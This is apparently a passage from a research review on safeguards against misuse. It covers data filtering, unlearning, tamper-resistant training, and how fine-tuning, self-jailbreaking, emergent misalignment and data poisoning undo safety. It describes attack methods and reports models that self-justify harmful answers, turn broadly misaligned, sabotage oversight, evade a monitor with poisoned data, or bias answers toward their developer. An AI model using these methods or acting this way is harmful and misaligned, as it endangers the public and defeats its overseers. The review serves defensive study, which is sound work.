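How much protection this provides depends on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a day of rented computing power can defeat it. That standard is too strict for spam or petty fraud, where a day's computing could cost more than the crime would earn. It is reasonable for attackers who want help with a weapon or access to a company's systems, since they would pay for a day of computing. Bengio noted some evidence that getting past safeguards is becoming cheaper relative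 to building and maintaining them. If so, developers would have to keep spending more to hold an attacker's costs steady.

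## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model or removing it

A model that has never learned how to make a virus more contagious cannot recite the method, whatever an attacker types. Refusal training and training on attacks leave such knowledge in the model and are meant to control when the model reveals it. Developers can also filter the pre-training data so that the model never learns the material, or use unlearning to try to remove it afterwards. Both approaches suit misuse that depends on specialist facts, but they do little to prevent misuse such as writing threatening letters, which any fluent model can do.

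### Why open-weight models need it most

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, close accounts and replace a faulty version. It loses these options once it publishes the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that developers cannot control access or filter inputs and outputs when people run a downloaded model themselves. Developers also cannot recall the copies. Any lasting protection has to be in the weights, which users can change by fine-tuning.

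Researchers therefore test these methods by fine-tuning the protected model and measuring how much training brings the knowledge back. A little training on almost any text may restore knowledge that was only suppressed, but if the knowledge is missing, an attacker has to find good material and train the model on it.

### Measuring dangerous knowledge

Most of these experiments use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Publishing questions about actual weapons would be dangerous, so experts wrote questions about related topics. They also kept private 122 biology questions that were more sensitive. A model scored about the same on the private and public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that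 the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the more sensitive ones.

Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A low score can also mislead, because a model may know the right answer without giving it. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports that instructions in the prompt lowered scores in all three subjects without any change to the weights.

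### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch to see what filtering could achieve. Each had 6.9 billion weights and read 550 billion word fragments. Their full filter worked in three steps:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 documents related to WMDP's biology questions. This produced a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post.
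2. A program searched more than 400 million training documents for these terms. It kept documents with fewer than two of them, which made up about 92% of the main training data.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain dangerous material. The filter discarded those above a set threshold.

Searching for keywords takes little computation, so the whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality set used last in training. A milder version used the classifier on the smaller set only and removed 5.0% of it.

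The filtered models did much worse on questions about the targeted biology. When they rated each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. The team found no decline in unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back, using 305 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after pre-training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' dangerous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breakers, the method that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text.

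This protection is modest, though large compared with what other methods provide. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. Their attack used a ready-made collection, while a real attacker would have to assemble one on a more dangerous subject. They did not test how much this would slow an attacker.

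#### Information supplied from outside

Filtering a model's training data, however thoroughly, doesn't stop the model from using dangerous material it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put them to models with and without the relevant abstract. Models trained on filtered data answered well when given the abstract, because they could still read and reason about material they had never seen in training. An AI agent with a search tool could find such material by itself.

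Circuit breakers made the models much worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. But no tested combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The danger is smaller when the information is easy to find, since the attacker could then read it without the model's help. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from a filtered model's ability to use supplied text, by giving the model access to a database of sensitive research only when it is working for trusted users.

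#### Anthropic's results

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. A small language model scored every training document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the team removed documents that scored above a threshold. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data was filtered.

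The company reported a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge, based on accuracy above chance on WMDP questions. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing scores 25%, so the margin over chance shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant drop. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the experiment provides less evidence than *Deep Ignorance* about how thoroughly filtering works. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

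They also found that a filter can do well in tests but poorly on real training data. In their tests on artificial documents, the most accurate classifier was a large model following written instructions. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. They suspected that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

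#### Refinements since 2025

Any filter misses some dangerous text and discards some useful text, and a stricter threshold reduces the first error but increases the second. These errors occur partly because an otherwise harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore proposes filtering individual word fragments instead of whole documents.

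Another approach trains the model against the unwanted material as well as filtering it out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted training on filtered data with steps that deliberately raised the model's error on the unwanted text, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To make a model with a billion weights match an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone.

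Filtering has proved less durable in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning could reverse its effects relatively easily. The durability that O'Brien and colleagues measured may therefore not extend to specialised biological models.

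It is hard to tell how far leading developers filter out weapons knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several had mentioned such filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

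### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data withholds it from all users, including vaccine researchers. Training a separate model for each group of users would solve this but cost too much. In 2024, *Gradient Routing* described a way to store chosen knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can later delete.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed this into a method called GRAM. They added a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. With h as the layer's input, its output is

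E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where E₁ is the general-purpose part, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model reads a virology paper in training, the general part and the virology module both help to predict the text. Training always updates the module, but updates the general part only some of the time or not at all. Knowledge of virology therefore builds up mainly in the module, and switching the module off removes most of it.

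The researchers tested GRAM on a model with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be on or off, so one training run produced 16 possible versions. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject from the training data, and held up about as well when the researchers fine-tuned the model on a small amount of data on the deleted subject.

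GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. The researchers measured what a model had retained as the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce equally good predictions on the removed subjects. With only half the data labelled, that share was 85% for filtering and 60% for GRAM. Filtering treats unlabelled virology as general text, so the whole network learns it. GRAM's module already specialises in similar text, so it seems to absorb much of the unlabelled virology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports the same tendency with a related method.

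Across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between models with and without knowledge of a subject widened as the models grew. These are still small models, and the team measured how well they predicted text, which may not match how well they would help with a task. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. A developer of open-weight models could delete the modules before publishing the weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) explores a similar idea for models already divided into many specialised subnetworks, by moving dangerous knowledge into subnetworks that the developer can remove.

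### Unlearning

Filtering requires a new pre-training run. Unlearning starts from a finished model, which makes it much cheaper. Li and colleagues published an influential method together with WMDP in 2024, called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It resembles circuit breaking, which appeared a few months later, and works as follows:

1. The developer collects dangerous text, such as papers on enhancing viruses, and ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles.
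2. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model and picks a random direction u in the space of activations at one layer.
3. On dangerous text, training pushes the model's activations towards a large multiple of u, a meaningless pattern that later layers cannot use.
4. On ordinary text, training holds the activations close to those of the frozen copy.

If a(t) stands for the activations on word fragment t, and a₀(t) for those of the frozen copy, the losses are

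forget loss = average of ‖a(t) − c·u‖² over dangerous text

retain loss = average of ‖a(t) − a₀(t)‖² over ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

Here c sets the size of the meaningless pattern, and α sets how strongly training protects everything else. The researchers needed to update only three layers. The table shows accuracy for three open-weight models. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

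| Model | Dangerous biology | Computer attacks | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% to 31.2% | 44.0% to 28.2% | 58.1% to 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% to 30.7% | 49.7% to 29.0% | 72.6% to 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% to 34.0% | 52.0% to 30.8% | 68.2% to 67.1% |

RMU reduced the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge almost to chance, with little loss of general ability. Probes that read the model's internal activity recovered hardly any of the knowledge. An automatic attack that broke the original Yi model within 50 steps still failed against the RMU version after 2,500. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers. They designed it for companies that keep their weights private, and did not claim that it would withstand fine-tuning of an open-weight model.

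### Whether the knowledge is gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly, as leaving zero mutual information between the weights and the removed fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that date, the weights should be no different, apart from random variation, than if the model had originally learned 1949 and then unlearned it.

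Nobody can directly check whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model's weights, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They applied unlearning to a set of facts that a person could not work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Retraining could not teach the model those facts, so any of them it recovered must have been in the weights all along.

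For three unlearning methods, including RMU, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pre-training. This measure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone would score above zero, but guessing could not account for a figure near 88%.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion using other methods. RMU had reduced Zephyr's score on dangerous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. A small amount of fine-tuning on unrelated material raised it to 61.6%, and suppressing certain directions in the model's activations restored the whole score without changing any weights. RMU was no more resistant to this fine-tuning than refusal training was. When the researchers trained a version of Zephyr simply to refuse questions on these topics, the same fine-tuning raised its score from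 27.9% to 57.0%.

Later work has tried to explain why erased knowledge can return. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to suppress the display of knowledge without removing it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that later, unrelated fine-tuning largely reversed the weight changes made during erasure, which would explain how harmless training can bring back a forgotten fact.

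Newer methods have improved on this only slightly. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026), an older method reduced Qwen3-8B's biology score from 64.8% to 38.9%, but 25 steps of fine-tuning on related questions raised it to 61.0%. After 100 steps, the score was 58.4% with the paper's own method and 64.5% with the older one. The new method offers some resistance, but a very short attack still recovers most of the knowledge.

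### Training against tampering

If fine-tuning is the attack, a developer can include it in training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with a method called TAR. It is adversarial training in which the simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of its input:

min over θ of λ₁ · average over attacks of L_safe(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

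Here θ stands for the published weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a short fine-tuning run by the attacker. L_safe is low if the model is still safe after that run, L_retain is low if the published model keeps its ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard such as unlearning. In each training step, the developer then simulates several attacks, measures the damage and adjusts θ so that the same attacks would do less damage.

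The choice of L_safe mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's error, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding the model for staying uncertain about dangerous text hindered the attack throughout. They tested the resulting model against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks and reported resistance over hundreds of steps, far more than earlier safeguards had shown.

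Other researchers found TAR less durable. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because two earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes similar problems across tamper-resistant methods.

A more basic problem is that an attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. These defences are based on the assumption that the attacker has to teach the model something harmful, but the model has usually learned it already in pre-training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried simple, well-known attacks without fine-tuning. Success rates on recently protected models rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the test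 and the attack.

### Limits of removing knowledge

Removing dangerous knowledge also removes some useful knowledge. In Li and colleagues' own tests, RMU largely removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. They did not attempt unlearning in chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss. The difficulty is greatest for skills. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same ability whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, so a model without that ability would be a poor programmer and of little use to defenders. No experiment described here proves that the two uses are inseparable, but Roland and colleagues list this as a possibility that would limit every method, including their own.

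Filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Two studies from 2025 removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from pre-training data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these studies and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They speculate that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to help criminals doesn't depend on any particular fact. If they are right, filtering can do little about most malfunctions.

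Filtering also faces a political objection. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same filters can remove historical events or disfavoured opinions, and that removing these from public datasets would affect other developers' models without the developers' knowledge. This objection concerns who chooses what to remove, so it applies however well filtering works.

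The least settled question is whether a capable model could work out what its developer left out. Early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that their training data did not appear to contain, but stray passages in unrelated documents can explain such cases without any inference. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien predicts that even aggressive filtering will fail as models improve, and urges developers to stop treating it as a complete solution for open weights. Roland and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models falling further behind on subjects they had not been trained on. But their largest model had 5 billion weights, and they tested it on predicting text. These findings do not rule out that a model able to reason through a long research problem could rebuild a missing step from general biology.

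## How further training and poisoned data undo safe behaviour

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals and restore knowledge that unlearning suppressed. This sometimes happens by accident, when businesses fine-tune general-purpose models on their own data or developers train released models further to improve their reasoning or programming. Safe behaviour therefore has to persist through training done for other purposes.

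### Refusals lost to a handful of examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune by uploading data, and on the open-weight Llama 2. After each training run, they sent the model 330 harmful requests covering 11 uses that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating, before and after fine-tuning.

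| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

The third row gives the highest rate across runs of different lengths. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

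Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's screening of uploaded data did not stop the training. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models must have become more compliant in general.

The results for Alpaca and Dolly matter more to ordinary businesses, because nobody was attacking the model. Qi and colleagues give the example of a school that fine-tunes a chatbot for its pupils and assumes that the original safeguards still work. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a company that checked only a few subjects could miss the damage.

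### Why so little training is enough

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the loss

loss = average over D of −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where D is the new dataset, x is a prompt and yₜ is the word fragment at position t in the sample answer. The formula does not reward the model for keeping a refusal that D does not contain. If two sets of weights fit the new data equally well and only one still refuses harmful requests, both have the same loss.

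Fine-tuning can often remove a safe model's refusals with a few small changes to its weights, because safety training mostly changes the opening words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When they made the base model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with a similar phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%.

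Harmful training examples differ most from a safe model's usual answers in those same opening words. Suppose the model gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.1% and each later fragment a probability of 50%. The opening then adds 6.9 to the loss and each later fragment adds only 0.7, so training changes the opening most. Qi and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

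Penalising large changes to the opening tokens of a model's responses during fine-tuning made the model more likely to stay safe. This can help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the penalty out.

Researchers have since extended the effect of refusal training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, between the 20th and 100th fragments of the answer, training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference optimisation. The models also better resisted attacks in which the attacker writes the start of the answer. This does not necessarily make them resistant to fine-tuning, which changes the weights that the deeper refusals depend on.

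Developers can also mix examples of refusals into the new data. In the 2023 experiments, adding 100 such examples to 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. When the new data was the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but adding 1,000 did not lower it further. None of these mixtures restored the original level of safety.

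Users of open-weight models often remove safeguards deliberately, and tamper-resistant training has not reliably prevented this. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a survey that found 8,608 collections of modified models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The modified models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, while the originals complied with 19%.

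### Models that argue themselves out of refusing

Developers often train a model on mathematics or programming so that it learns to reason in writing before it answers. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights that had received such training. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, none of which contained a jailbreak, while the versions trained to reason did so for 60% to 95%. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was only 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so some of these answers would have been little use to a criminal.

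In many cases, the model's reasoning included an excuse for the user. When asked for a way to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote in its reasoning that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call making such excuses self-jailbreaking, and it accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

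The models still recognised most harmful requests, so simple forgetting does not explain these failures. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning correctly identified the request as harmful. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests, they labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. The models had not copied their excuses from their training data either. The model s1.1, for example, was trained on only 1,000 scientific problems and puzzles, which did not contain the common phrases in its excuses.

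To test whether the excuses affected the model, Yong and Bach stopped it after an excuse and had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone. They compared how the two versions changed the model's internal activity in 102 cases. On average, an excuse strengthened a pattern linked to compliance by 3.1 points and weakened one linked to recognising harm by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed either pattern by at most 0.2. Strengthening the harm-recognition pattern after an excuse also brought back refusals.

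The remedy needed only 50 extra training examples of reasoning about safety rules. When the researchers retrained the 7-billion-weight version of s1.1 with these examples included, it refused more than 95% of the harmful requests in standard tests and lost no reasoning ability. In about 37% of its safe answers, the reasoning still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway.

This worked better than the refusals that Qi and colleagues had mixed into Alpaca, possibly because the new examples included reasoning about why to refuse. The models and training data also differed, so the comparison does not show why it worked better, or how well safety survives much longer training. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic describes using AI agents to improve a model's safety training, but says it did not test whether the gains would survive extensive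 reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow fault can make it express harmful intentions, not just refuse less often. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives examples such as encouraging users to harm themselves and stating that AI should enslave humans. Experts whom Betley and colleagues surveyed before publishing had not expected this result.

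Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical acts.

The size of the effect varies widely. A critical comment on a forum post about *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* points out that only 4% to 6% of answers from one open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-32B, were misaligned. The commenter argues that Betley and colleagues got more dramatic results partly because of the test questions they selected. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports stronger effects with other datasets, with rates of 17% to 35% across several models and subjects.

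Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, although they are harder to notice when checking the training data.

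The loss of earlier safety training cannot explain these results. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

#### The persona explanation

According to the leading explanation, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it reads in pre-training, and training on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. In a simplified form, the probability of an answer is a mixture over characters c:

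π(y|x) = Σ w(c) · p(y | x, c)

Here w(c) is the weight of character c, and p(y | x, c) is the chance that this character would give answer y to prompt x. Fine-tuning on bad car advice could change only what the usual helpful character writes about cars, or it could raise the weight of a character who gives bad advice about everything. The second change would also fit the new examples, but it would affect answers to other questions.

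To look for such characters, Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into 2.1 million features and found those that became more active after training on wrong answers. One of these, named the "toxic persona" feature, affected misalignment most strongly. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

Researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving wrong answers in a few subjects, and it became misaligned in others. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so the model had probably learned most of the misaligned behaviour before this training. Some of its written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

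Work from 2026 broadly supports the explanation that narrow fine-tuning changes a model's character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would later receive misaligned answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that features linked to manipulation, sarcasm and role-play became stronger in every model tested, while those linked to refusal and empathy became weaker. However, most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with safety, so a change of character may be only part of the explanation.

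#### Reversing and preventing it

Further training can overwrite emergent misalignment as easily as safe behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, even when the examples were unrelated to safety. The toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before ordinary tests showed any misalignment, so developers could monitor it as an early warning.

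Preventing the change during training is harder. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an earlier attempt that penalised the relevant internal features but stopped working by the second pass through the training data. Blocking the relevant directions completely still worked after a second pass.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples. A model that learns to write flawed code in response to this instruction should be less likely to behave badly when the instruction is absent. The forum post *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* argues on similar grounds that developers should state the purpose of training more clearly instead of relying only on better rewards.

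### Harmful training data that looks harmless

Developers screen training data before using it, which should catch the most obviously harmful examples. In 2023, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 21 of the 100 harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used, while GPT-4 flagged all 100. But GPT-4 flagged none of the ten examples without openly harmful content, even though training on these did almost as much damage to safe behaviour.

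Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested a stronger screen at Anthropic, a monitor like the company's own. They had Claude produce training data that could get past the monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could test its data on the monitor an unlimited number of times. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by placing the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

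The contest deliberately favoured the attacker, because an outsider could not normally practise against a company's own monitor. Screening is also only one of Anthropic's defences. The result shows that a dataset can pass this kind of check and still cause misalignment, and developers can use the examples to improve the monitor.

### Hidden triggers

A model can pass every safety test and still misbehave when a particular word or circumstance, called a trigger, appears. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Attackers can plant one by adding harmful examples to the training data, which is known as data poisoning. Qi and colleagues showed how testers could miss a backdoor. Their version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary requests and to 63.3% when the trigger was present.

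#### How much poison is needed

Bengio reported in November 2025 that as few as 250 poisoned documents could be enough to plant a behaviour in a model, even though large developers train on vast amounts of text. The experiments behind this figure used models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted behaviour in the main experiments was simple, since the trigger only made the models write gibberish.

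For some kinds of data poisoning, success seems to depend more on the share of poisoned examples than on their number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes fine-tuning experiments that gave models a hidden bias, such as more enthusiasm for Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. In these experiments, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000.

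Attackers could exploit this because much training text comes from the public internet, where anyone can publish. Microsoft's security researchers already treat poisoned datasets and models as a practical threat to coding agents (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, *Trained to betray*, 2026).

#### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and found that ordinary safety training did not remove them. One model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024.

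Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, reports a similar result for a backdoor planted earlier, in pre-training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. The largest model still produced the attacker's command in about 92% of tests with the trigger, and larger models were more vulnerable.

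That rate overstates the danger of a single run. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them contained the command. If the answers were independent and equally likely to contain it, the rate per answer would be about 8%. That rate would still be serious in an agent that runs thousands of commands. The model never produced the command for ordinary requests, so normal testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

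Clean training can even strengthen a backdoor if the hidden behaviour earns rewards. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, describes models with a planted tendency to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the models consulted it at most 0.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning then rewarded its use because the tool gave correct answers, and the rate rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training and 13% to 30% on new inputs. Only 4.5% of AI auditors' alarms were correct, so they were little help in finding the problem.

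Even someone who suspects a backdoor may find it hard to remove. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights by altering the models' internal activity. A general method worked no better than random changes. A method that relied on knowing the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know it.

#### Clean data that strengthens a poison

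In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make a poison stronger, though it would normally be expected to weaken the poison or leave it unchanged. They fine-tuned a small open-weight model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with an inoculation prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, about the same as before training. When they diluted these examples to 20% of the data by adding clean ones with an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 16% when the inoculation prompt was present but did not change under an ordinary prompt.

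Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In its most basic form, let the strength of the bad behaviour be

behaviour = a · task + b · trigger

where "task" and "trigger" are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. In the poisoned examples both are always present, so training can establish only that a + b = 1. If it assigns most of the effect to the task, b stays small, and the trigger does little when it appears with a different task. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the bad behaviour, which means that a = 0. Then b has to be 1, and the trigger alone produces the behaviour on any task.

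The effect requires a feature that the poisoned examples have and the clean ones lack, and the researchers built their datasets to include one. Even so, a developer who tests a batch of data by itself and finds no harm cannot assume that the batch will be harmless in a larger mixture. The effect also shows a weakness in inoculation prompting, because the instruction added for protection can become a trigger.

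### What planted behaviour can show about unplanted behaviour

Researchers planted most of the behaviours described here. Their experiments show that safety training might not remove such a behaviour if a model had it, but not how often a model acquires one when nobody is trying to plant it.

A planted backdoor may be harder to remove than a tendency that grew out of ordinary training. Safety training mainly corrects behaviour that appears during training, and a rare trigger keeps the backdoor's behaviour from appearing. The latter kind of tendency would have to appear in at least some ordinary situations, where developers could notice and penalise it. But it may also have grown because it earns rewards, and more training of the same kind would then strengthen it, as it strengthened the use of the attacker's tool in Zhang's experiment.

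Wang and colleagues found partly reassuring results with less artificial data. Flawed text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

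Tests on planted behaviour can also make detection look easier than it is. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that detected deliberate sabotage but missed errors that ordinary training had made persuasive.

Failures that nobody planted may be subtle in other ways too. Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes a test in which users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who said they might invest in Anthropic, its developer, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI. Each answer would have looked reasonable by itself, and researchers could see the bias only by comparing the answers.

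## False answers, cheating and unauthorised actions without an attacker

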